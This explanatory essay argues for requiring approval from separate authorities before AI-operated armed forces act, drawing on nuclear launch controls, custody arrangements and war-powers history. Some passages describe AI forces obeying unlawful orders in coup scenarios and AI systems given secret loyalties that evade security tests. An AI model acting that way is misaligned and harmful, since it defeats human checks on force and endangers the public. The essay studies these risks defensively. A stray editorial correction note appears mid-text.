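# Requiring Approval from Separate Authorities Before AI Forces Act

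## Why power over armed force is divided, and what AI forces change

Multi-party authorization is any arrangement in which an act cannot go ahead until two or more parties have approved it. Its best-known military use is nuclear. When Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, compared the nine nuclear-armed states, they found that all except North Korea, about which outsiders know little, claim to require two people at some point between a leader's order and a launch. Some researchers now propose a version for AI forces, meaning armed units, crewed or uncrewed, whose actions AI systems largely choose or carry out in place of soldiers. Such forces would stay inactive until several key holders had each approved. (A key holder is a person or body whose approval the arrangement requires, whether or not a physical key exists.)

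Constitutions divide power over armed force so that no one person can use it alone, an aim much older than AI. But the way they divide it is very different from requiring several authorities to approve each action.

### Division by function and over time

In the United States, for example, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, and make the rules that govern both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Congress also provides for calling out the militia, the part-time forces of the states, while the states appoint the militia's officers and train its members. The President is Commander in Chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) on the presidency notes that the Constitution does not define that office's powers or how far Congress may influence command.

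The Senate helps decide who commands below the President, because officers' appointments need its consent. According to Justia's *The President as Commander of the Armed Forces*, a legal commentary, a statute also bars the President from dismissing an officer in peacetime except under a court-martial sentence or in mitigation of one. The President can still displace an officer by appointing someone else to the post with the Senate's consent, and Congress has never tried to limit dismissals in wartime.

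The US Constitution divides power over the army by function, with Congress regulating it and the President commanding it. In *Blackstone's Commentaries* (1803), the jurist St. George Tucker compared the President with the king of England and thought it an important restriction that the President could not write the army's rules himself. Chief Justice Salmon Chase described the limit on Congress in 1866, writing that it may pass any law essential to fighting a war except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." The line between regulating an army and directing it has been hard to find in practice.

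The Constitution also divides power between successive Congresses. Congress may not appropriate money for armies for more than two years at a time, so each newly elected House can refuse to keep funding them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* recounts that at the Constitutional Convention, Elbridge Gerry wanted a one-year limit and objected to peacetime armies altogether, while Roger Sherman replied that two years better fitted the legislature's own cycle. Navy funding has no such limit. Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026) cites James Madison's reason, which was that a government could not turn ships against its own people's liberties.

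One founding-era critic doubted the limit would hold. His objection, which appears in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12*, was that an army, once raised, would have little difficulty getting Congress to fund it. He was largely right. In 1904 a three-page opinion by Solicitor General Henry Hoyt confined the limit to little more than soldiers' pay, excluding weapons, vehicles and fuel. In 2025 Congress made a single four-year military appropriation of $156 billion. The *Just Security* article, which argues for reviving the clause, estimates that roughly 68% of military funding complies with it, down from 83%. The states' role has shrunk too. A 1916 act brought the militia under national control, and the Constitution does not require that governors have a veto over federal training abroad.

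Individual orders do not need a second approval under this scheme. Once an army has funding and officers, the President can order a division to move without a countersignature from Congress, a court or a governor. A Department of Defense directive makes the President the sole authority even for the use of nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais observe that once Congress has appropriated funds, it has little say over how the President uses the forces, beyond its power to declare war.

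### The people who carry out orders

The people who would have to carry out an unlawful order can stop it by refusing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that even dictators need military personnel to use force and civil servants to govern, and that this need spreads power through a society. No constitution had to create this check, because there was no way to run an army without people.

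Subordinates can obstruct unlawful orders. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) says that American officials who refuse to break the law have legal protection against losing their jobs over it, and that those who comply may face prosecution under a later president. Subordinates also have their own consciences and political views. Some speak up, which is how the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public, and others work slowly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* counts refusal and foot-dragging among the checks that automation could remove, and cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024.

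An AI system cannot go to prison or lose a pension. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimize government AI systems to obey their superiors and ultimately the president. They add that such systems will not leak information and may act faster than a court can issue an injunction.

Forethought is less sure that obedience to one person would be the default, because military systems will attract scrutiny and many people will press for them to follow the law. It worries about what happens if nobody settles whom the systems should obey. In one of its scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry while tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances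 the robots will carry out an illegal order. A plotter would not need the whole army to stage a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

The human check may have been weak, though. Lewis and Tertrais think that discipline would lead troops to follow even a nuclear order in the vast majority of cases. In *NC3 Decision Making*, a study of who should hold nuclear authority, the historian Wellerstein (2019) asks why, if people rely on an informal military veto, no one has made it formal. An ad hoc veto creates uncertainty in a crisis, and a military veto is hard to reconcile with civilian control. Soldiers have also mounted coups, as well as stopped them.

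In terms of numbers, these objections seem to narrow the argument more than they defeat it.

(Correction: strike the previous sentence, which is garbled and in the first person. The paragraph should read as follows.)

These objections narrow the argument but do not defeat it. A leader can usually get one crew to obey one order. Holding a capital against the courts, the legislature and the public is harder. Even a few battalions include a thousand or more people, who must keep cooperating for days, and any of them may refuse orders or leak the plan. AI forces could reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to nearly zero.

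The division of power written into the Constitution would also weaken. On Hoyt's reading, the two-year limit on army funding covers little beyond pay, so it would apply to almost none of the spending on an army made mostly of machines. Senate consent applies to officers, and an automated force may need fewer of them.

One remedy is to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse unlawful orders. This works only if someone can verify what a system will do, and Forethought warns that developers could give systems secret loyalties that pass security tests. Another remedy is to require keys from separate authorities, which restores the need for several people's consent. If the lock is outside the AI system, it does not depend on the system being loyal. Forethought lists multi-party authorization among the rules it would like to see for autonomous weapons.

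### Authorization and enabling

"Approval" can mean authorization, which is an order or permission to act from someone entitled to give it, or enabling, which makes the weapon or machine physically able to act. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains that nuclear forces use separate codes for the two. Authenticating codes certify that the sender has the legal right to give the order, while enabling codes unlock missiles or warheads. A crew with an authentic order but no enabling code has permission but cannot fire, while a thief with the enabling code can fire without permission.

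In most nuclear-armed states, the people who can order a launch rank far above those who can carry one out. The American President cannot launch a weapon directly and is in essence "asking" the military to act, according to Air University's *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization*. Missile crews have the weapons but need a launch code from outside, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. A two-person rule requires two authorized people to act together to take a sensitive step. It divides the ability to launch but not the authority to order a launch, which often rests with one leader.

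AI forces could close the gap between the authority to order force and the ability to use it. If machines act on any authenticated message from their commander, the commander has both and doesn't need a crew to carry out the order. A law requiring two signatures would not change this if the machines still responded to one, because they would carry out the commander's order even when it was illegal.

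### Always and never

A safeguard on armed force can fail by allowing force it should block or by blocking force it should allow. The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule." Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) that measures that help with one half of the rule often hurt the other. They add a third requirement, unusually strict civilian control, which can make the first two harder to reconcile.

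Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each key holder has a 95% chance of approving a proper order in time and a 10% chance of approving an improper one, independently of the others. With one holder, those are the chances that each kind of order goes through. If three holders must all approve, the chances fall to 0.95³, or about 86%, for proper orders and 0.1³, or 0.1%, for improper ones. Each extra holder lowers the chance that a proper order goes through by about five percentage points and cuts the chance of misuse tenfold. But the tenfold cut depends on the holders deciding independently. If the same patron picks all three and they always approve improper orders together, the chance of misuse stays at 10%, while proper orders still go through only 86% of the time.

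Military planners have sometimes met the "always" demand through predelegation, which gives subordinates advance permission to act in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower approved such instructions for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, for cases where there was no time to reach him. Feaver and Geers point out that predelegation cannot work if a coded lock blocks a commander who has lost contact. That commander must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, and could therefore issue an unauthorized order that looks valid. Fast-moving AI forces would create the same temptation to give subordinates this power in advance.

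Shared decisions may be less of a disadvantage than they seem. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states that require a collective decision to use nuclear weapons as less credible than states that rely on one leader. That finding is about deterrence and does not show how a slower force would fare in a battle between machines.

### Five questions

What a key is worth depends on details that the number of keys does not reveal. Five questions bring them out.

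1. Who appoints and can remove each key holder? In China, as Wellerstein describes the system, the heads of two committees must both initiate nuclear use, but in 2019 the same man headed both. Israel reportedly avoids this: when the prime minister is also defense minister, another minister takes the second role.

2. What does the holder know when asked? Someone who sees only a code can check only the code. At least one American submarine captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime, which he could do only because he would know that it was peacetime.

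3. Does the force stay inactive without the key? If it does not, the key holder controls a legal permission, and a commander willing to break the law can go ahead.

4. Which acts does the key cover? Robots that need approval to fire but not to move could still surround a parliament. Hoyt's opinion shows how a check can survive on paper while its coverage shrinks.

5. Who can change the scheme? American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Defense Department directive that, as Forethought notes, officials could rescind at any point. Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it expects some, such as technically enforced terms of service, to be beyond the reach of any one actor.

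## The two-person rule in nuclear launch crews

The US Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, the Albuquerque Journal reports. Crews of two officers control them from underground capsules. These crews are the best-documented example of a two-person rule because the Air Force has publicly described much of their procedure.

### From the order to the launch

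A launch order begins with the President, who has to prove only his or her identity. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a duty officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the President gives the response printed on a laminated card. If the response is correct, the command center sends the order straight to the crews, together with a code that unlocks the missiles the President has chosen.

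The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have proceeded in Delta One, a Cold War capsule that is now a historic site. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the speaker. The two officers verify that the message is authentic, open a small red safe and each take out a launch key. They strap themselves into their chairs. The commander calls out the code letter by letter while the deputy checks and repeats it, and at the end of the countdown they turn their keys at the same time.

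In Delta One the key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once. Officers now sit side by side, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Missile launch control center*. They must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, which takes four hands.

The crew also has to enable the missile with a code before the key turn has any effect. Even then, one crew cannot launch alone. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, Wiese explains that a crew's key turn sends only one "launch vote" to the missile. A second vote has to come from another capsule or an airborne command post. Then the silo doors open and the missiles launch. According to the Park Service, the crew's part takes less than five minutes and the flight takes another half hour.

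### Two votes out of five

Five capsules share a squadron of 50 missiles. Each is primarily responsible for ten but can command all 50. A launch requires any two of the five capsules, and both officers in each must act. This is in effect a threshold scheme, an arrangement better known from cryptography, in which any k of n holders can use a key but fewer cannot. A launch therefore takes four of the ten officers on duty, and those four must make up two complete crews. Only 10 of the 210 possible groups of four meet that condition.

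The scheme includes a weak veto. One capsule can delay a launch by trying to inhibit it, but Wiese reports that several other capsules together can override the attempt if the launch is authorized.

Simply refusing to vote achieves even less. To keep the count below two, four of the five crews would have to withhold their votes, which requires at least one officer in each of those four capsules to refuse. Even then, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio if they were in a mode that accepts its signals. The system also has a single-vote mode as a backup, presumably for a war in which only one capsule survives.

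The Air Force makes refusal this ineffective because it wants the two-vote rule to serve both halves of the always/never rule. A rogue crew should not be able to launch alone, and a crew that refuses a valid order should not be able to block it.

### What the second officer prevents

The rule protects well against a single bad actor. An officer who has become deranged or taken a bribe cannot send a vote without a colleague's help, and the two still need a second crew in another capsule to launch. The rule also catches slips, such as a misread letter, because the deputy repeats each letter. It protects less against errors that both officers share. They hear the same message and compare it with codes from the same safe, so neither would catch an order that someone higher up sent by mistake with the correct codes.

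The two key holders are also not very independent of each other, since one commands the other. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, crew commanders were generally first lieutenants who had already spent at least a year and a half as deputies, so both officers had done the same job and answered to the same superiors.

The Air Force also screens launch crews through its Personnel Reliability Program. Wiese writes that the program weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people who would be "less likely to turn keys when ordered." The second group could include anyone with serious doubts about obeying.

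Crews have not always kept to the rule. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that for years crew members slept on duty, although two people were supposed to watch each other whenever they were near the controls, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, decided to allow naps. To compensate, it removed the unlock code from the capsules so that an officer whose partner was asleep would not have it. Crews would receive the code only with a launch order.

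That safeguard depends on the crews not having the code, and Blair and colleagues point out that this may change after the first launch. A president who orders a limited strike has reasons to release further codes at the same time, in case a missile fails or communications break down. One of these, the universal unlock code, would let crews fire all their missiles. Two votes would then be physically enough for launches that the President never ordered.

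Withdrawing the codes is slow because changing them at a missile base often takes a full day, and a submarine may first need days or weeks to return to port. Any force that stayed enabled after its authorization ended, including an AI force, would have the same problem.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973, during President Nixon's Watergate scandal, Harold Hering was training to join a launch crew. He was an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that some check kept one man from ordering a launch on a whim. His course had covered the checks on launch crews at length, but he told Radiolab (2017) that there was "a complete void or blackout" about the level where the order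 begins.

The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, according to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The blog's fuller version of the question is how an officer in a bunker could know that the order was legal, considered and sane. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) concludes that the question has no good answer.

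The launch procedure requires the officers to check only that the order is authentic. It does not require them to consider whether the order is lawful or what state of mind the President was in. They work underground and have only minutes to think about either question.

The Minuteman two-person rule binds only the crews who carry out a launch order, though such a rule could also bind the person who gives it. It makes a launch without a presidential order very unlikely, but it does not stop the President from ordering one. Requiring votes from more crews would hardly change this. A second crew is a good safeguard against a rogue first crew because the two are unlikely to go wrong at the same time. But a reckless presidential order reaches every crew at once with valid codes, and every crew checks it in the same way.

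In another post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein asks why the United States applies a two-person rule to commanders but not to the Commander in Chief. He finds nothing to suggest that the President's advisers can do more than advise. Members of Congress have proposed bills to change this.

Even the general in charge of the nuclear forces probably could not stop an order he thought illegal. When a Senate committee took up the subject in 2017, The Durango Herald reported Blair's explanation that the order goes to the general and the launch crews at the same time, so a message telling the crews to stop would arrive too late.

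Air University's 2024 article on the President's authority disagrees, arguing that critics wrongly imagine a powerless and intimidated military and that the country can count on its officers' integrity. That may well be true of the senior officers a president would consult beforehand. But integrity is harder to rely on in the launch capsules, where the Air Force has screened out people likely to refuse and two crews can carry out a launch even if three others refuse.

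Automating both key holders would leave Hering's question unanswered. Two AI systems that each verified a commander's signature would closely reproduce the Minuteman rule, and both would accept an unlawful order with a valid signature.

### Submarine B-59

The most famous story of a key holder who refused comes from the Soviet navy. In the popular version, the rule kept the man who wanted to fire from acting alone.

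On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the usual version of what happened on board, but warns that the details are controversial. In this version, the captain could fire the torpedo only if all three senior officers consented. Captain Valentin Savitsky gave the order and one officer supported him, but Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused.

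If that is right, the rule was much stricter than the one for Minuteman crews, since a single refusal was enough to prevent the weapon's use. But the evidence for a vote is weak.

The story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C, men fainting in the bad air, and a captain who could not reach Moscow. After an especially violent explosion, Savitsky told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or anyone refusing.

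*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the commanders of the other submarines do not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov himself thought an accident was a greater danger than an unauthorized launch.

The National Security Archive (2022) published a different account from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group. In his account, the danger came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky believed the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

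Ketov was not aboard B-59. Two of its crew members confirm the order to prepare the torpedo, but neither witnessed the exchange on the tower. Peace News, summarizing the historian Serhii Plokhy's work on their memories, suggests that both stories could be true, with one order given underwater and another on the surface.

Arkhipov spoke about the episode in public only once, in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he describes the gunfire and the blinding lights, and says that a commander might instinctively have ordered a dive. He does not mention a vote or his own role in the decision. He quotes the battle instructions, which let a commander use conventional weapons on orders from the head of the navy or in response to an armed attack.

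Accounts also conflict on who had to consent to firing a nuclear torpedo. According to The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the other three submarines needed the approval of only their two most senior officers. Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes the three-way vote as a promise the officers had made to one another in case they could not reach Moscow. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, which suggests that the captain could decide alone. Yet on B-130, another of the submarines, a security officer reportedly warned the captain that he could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Russia has kept documents on the operation secret, which makes it harder to tell which account is correct.

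Historians disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing the torpedo. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, Sherwin holds that all versions agree on the basic point that Savitsky would have fired had Arkhipov not intervened. Sergey Radchenko is much more skeptical. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he describes the evidence as contradictory oral history and endorses another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small."

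Savitsky probably lost his composure, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The formal veto is the least well-supported part of the story. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov was useful because he was standing where he could see the American signals and judge for himself whether the submarine was under attack. He also held the same rank as the captain and did not belong to the regular crew. A Minuteman deputy has neither advantage. No rule had put Arkhipov there. Ketov writes that he "happened to be on board."

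## Civilian custody of nuclear weapons and missiles with two national keys

Both officers in a Minuteman launch capsule work for the Air Force, but two arrangements from the early nuclear age divided control between separate institutions. From the end of 1946, a civilian agency kept America's atomic bombs while the military kept the bombers. From 1959, Britain and the United States each held a key to the same missiles in eastern England.

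### Bombs without bombers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five full-time civilian commissioners, and made it responsible for developing, making and keeping nuclear weapons. Congress had rejected a rival bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board. According to the Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), supporters of civilian control thought it would attract scientists and look better abroad. They also believed that, as a constitutional principle, civilians directly responsible to the President should control so great a force.

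The design of the bombs gave the AEC physical control as well as legal title. A bomb of the period came in two parts, a large assembly containing the high explosive and a small core of plutonium or uranium. Computers Are Bad's *nuclear safety* (2023), a blog essay on weapon design, describes how the cores were kept in special vaults that only a few AEC employees could unlock. An Air Force general who wanted to drop an atomic bomb without orders had aircraft and crews but needed a core from the AEC, which had no bombers of its own.

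The AEC did not have the staff to inspect and maintain the weapons, so the military did this under AEC supervision. At one storage depot, Site Baker, eleven AEC employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. The civilians could hardly have fought off the soldiers, but to take a weapon the soldiers would have had to break into a vault in front of another agency's employees, which is much harder to pass off as routine than loading a bomb already in their possession.

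AEC custody restrained the military but not the President. The Act let him direct the AEC, without anyone's consent, to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. Every later transfer relied on that clause or its successor.

### The military's case

The armed services wanted custody of the bombs from the start. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the services to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wrote to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs without custody of them. But Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain.

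General Kenneth Nichols drafted the fullest statement of the military's case, which reflects the "always" half of the always/never rule, in 1948. He wanted the chain of command to run straight from the President to the units that would fight. He wrote that a function "controlled by two masters" leaves room for a failure to act, more from confusion than from bad faith. He also argued that men who would have to use a weapon in battle needed to handle and repair it beforehand.

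His argument grew stronger that June, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe while the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On July 21 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman for custody of the stockpile. Truman refused, and three days later he declared publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. The services and the AEC went back to rehearsing an emergency handover.

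### How custody passed to the military

The transfers began with the Korean War. In the summer of 1950, Truman let the military take non-nuclear bomb assemblies to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the nuclear cores in the United States, ready to be flown out if he approved. This shortened the delay before the bombs could be used.

In April 1951 Truman also ordered a small number of cores handed over, for storage on Guam. The AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, heard of the request indirectly and called the White House, where he learned that Truman had already decided. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* forwarded an AEC chronology to Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961. According to the chronology, Dean saw the order as ending the AEC's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. At least one commissioner already thought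 AEC custody was "an empty concept."

President Eisenhower went further. In June 1953 he approved enough cores to match the assemblies already stored on ships and on territory where the United States did not need another government's consent. By October 1954 the military's requests would have taken about 45% of the stockpile. In 1955 he reserved custody of weapons above 600 kilotons for the AEC, even at bomber bases and aboard ships. The AEC then had to post civilians to all these places, which proved impractical at sea. In the fall of 1956 it named the commanding officers of the bases and ships as its custodians, which made the officers who might want to use a weapon without permission responsible for withholding it.

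In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Department of Defense also agreed on how to transfer the AEC's remaining weapons in an emergency. Any one of several senior commanders could start the transfer by declaring an emergency, and the President would receive an immediate report that it had begun. Under a 1960 revision, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority could order the transfer, and AEC custodians would release the weapons only on a written certificate containing a code word. By then, however, the AEC held few weapons to which the procedure could apply.

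Changes in weapon design removed the physical basis of the arrangement. Fitting a core took time and trained people, and it was dangerous. In 1957 the United States introduced the W-25, a small warhead for an air-to-air missile and the first with a fully sealed design. Once the core was permanently inside, whoever held the weapon also held the core. The stockpile also grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959. In an undated statement, *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the Department of Defense argued that dividing storage, maintenance and security between two agencies harmed readiness. In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the department custody of every weapon already dispersed to the forces, roughly four-fifths of the total.

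The AEC once used its remaining custody to delay a transfer. In February 1961, weeks after President Kennedy took office, its acting chairman put off carrying out Eisenhower's last transfer order so that the new president could review it. The commissioners were worried about sending more weapons abroad and about moving others from AEC sites to military bases. The Joint Chiefs protested. In May Kennedy approved the plan but barred additional weapons for allied forces, and the AEC released only a first batch until the White House explained his terms. The AEC was able to get a few months' delay and a second review because it still held the weapons and Kennedy was willing to listen.

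By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had custody of only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6% of the stockpile, and stored them at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the Pentagon, which would eliminate 36 positions and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. According to the Pentagon's history, the time for operational decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes, and AEC custody of warheads already mounted on missiles would have seriously weakened the deterrent.

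None of this required a constitutional amendment. People disagreed about whether it weakened civilian control. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatrick told Kennedy that it did not, and his view had some merit because the law requires the Secretary of Defense to be a civilian. But the Secretary is in the chain of command that the troops obey. The AEC was outside it, so a general who ignored the Secretary would still have had to get a core from the AEC.

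### Thor: one missile, two governments

Thor was an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 of them, but the warheads stayed under American control. The Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains that the 1946 Act required this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the RAF took over the first squadron in June 1959, and an American detachment stayed with it to keep the warheads and receive American orders to release them.

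The British government had political reasons for wanting a key. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) recounts that the Labour opposition was attacking ministers for having little control over American nuclear operations in Britain. The government asked for a clause that "would at least appear" to give it some physical control over missiles on American bases. The February 1958 agreement made any launch a joint decision and enforced this with two physical keys.

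A launch order had to come through two chains of command, one from the US Strategic Air Command to the American officer at the site and the other from the Air Ministry in London to the RAF crew. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so Britain could prevent a launch and the United States could keep the warhead from exploding. Presumably the RAF could have fired a missile with only its own key, but the warhead would have been inert.

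The two key holders were much more independent of each other than the members of a Minuteman crew. They served in different militaries, and neither government could appoint, promote or punish the other's officer.

At first the planners also meant to store the warheads away from the missiles. A Thor would take 57 hours to make ready if its warhead was at the Lakenheath air base, 24 hours if it was at one of the four main Thor bases, and 15 minutes if it was already on the missile. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and officials concluded that without fitted warheads Thor would be "largely valueless." In May 1960 they decided to fit them. American control then depended only on holding one of the two keys. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, received a warning that this was legally awkward, because if holding one of two keys amounted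 to exclusive custody, the British could claim exclusive custody too.

The keys were also imperfect. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual-key control was "a game we all played," apparently to expose its weaknesses. Twigge and Scott think it possible that a British crew could have armed a missile in a crisis, but virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. Two identical-looking keys thus gave the two governments vetoes of different strength, because the rest of the launch crew was British.

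The two governments had to agree only on a launch, so Britain could raise the missiles' alert level on its own. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the head of RAF Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. He was within his authority, and the American unit would have known, but raising an alert can frighten an adversary. The British government had already decided that summer to retire Thor, which was costly and could never be a satisfactory weapon for retaliation. The last missiles were taken out of service in August 1963.

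### One sentry with a carbine

Under a 1957 NATO plan, the United States supplied nuclear weapons for allied forces in continental Europe. American custody was supposed to mean that no one could get at a weapon without authorization except by force, but the definition did not specify how much force. According to the Pentagon's history, the word "custody" did not appear in the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited foreign "possession."

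For slower weapons, the American custodian kept an essential part. For the Honest John rocket, this was the core or, if the warhead was sealed, an arming plug that the warhead needed to detonate. The plug preserved a little of the old separation. The custodian inserted the core or plug only after authenticating an order.

There was no time for that when aircraft were on alert. NATO's supreme commander authorized two aircraft in each of the more capable allied squadrons to stand ready to take off within 15 minutes, with complete weapons aboard.

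In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured nuclear sites in Europe. On runways in Germany and Turkey, they found armed aircraft with local pilots in the cockpits, and the visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist traveling with them, asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. In Agnew's own version, quoted by Gizmodo, his advice was to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it."

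Agnew gave that account years later, and retellings may have embellished it, but a record from the time describes much the same scene. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, describes two armed F-84F aircraft at an allied base in early 1961. An American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room, four guards stood outside a fence, and a single American serviceman inside the fence had custody of both weapons. Wiesner said the allies could take off with the bombs if they wanted to, and he thought the United States was breaking its own law.

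He was less worried about Thor because its warhead stayed unarmed unless the American at the site acted, whereas an aircraft would leave with its bomb unless the sentry stopped it. The sentry had to recognize an unauthorized takeoff, decide to open fire on an ally and succeed, all within moments. A human supervisor who watches AI forces but controls nothing they need to act would be in the same position.

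Even a real key is a safeguard only while the right person has it. At the same meeting, Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official, said a congressman had found the American "key" to a two-key system hanging on a control-room wall.

The committee's report accused the Defense and State Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Act. Officials had assured Congress in 1958 that nuclear components would stay separate from aircraft and missiles, but the alert procedures took effect in July 1960 without the committee's knowledge. The departments insisted that the United States still had custody. The critics disagreed among themselves about when custody ended. Senator Clinton Anderson thought it ended when the bomb was loaded onto an allied aircraft, and Representative Chet Holifield thought it ended when the aircraft took off. Among other remedies, the committee recommended a coded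 lock, the permissive action link, for every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

### India's separated warheads

India is the usual modern example of custody divided among institutions. Outside analysts have long believed that its civilian atomic energy establishment kept the nuclear cores, its defense research organization kept the rest of the warhead, and the armed services kept the missiles and aircraft. India does not publish the details. This arrangement suits a country that has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, because it can accept some delay before retaliating.

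Newer weapons make the separation harder to keep. India has tested missiles that travel sealed in a launch canister, which allows the warhead to stay fitted. In 2018 it announced the first deterrent patrol by one of its missile submarines. During a war, the submarine could not return to port to collect warheads from another agency. If it carries complete weapons, the civilian custodians must consent before it sails, possibly months before anyone knows what the weapons might be used for.

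## Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is the coded lock that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recommended after its tour of NATO bases. It sits inside a nuclear weapon and keeps anyone from arming it without the right code. If an allied pilot got past the sentry and took off without permission, the PAL would keep him from setting off the bomb.

A PAL is a security device that has to stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, so its code must be secret. Separate safety mechanisms keep a fire or a crash from detonating the weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a talk based on open sources, notes that one such mechanism waits for a 24-bit signal that is not classified. This signal need not be secret because the mechanism guards against stray signals, not against people who know the right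 one.

### Kennedy's directive

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened, Kennedy asked for a task force under General Earle Partridge to work urgently on controlling the weapons already there, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

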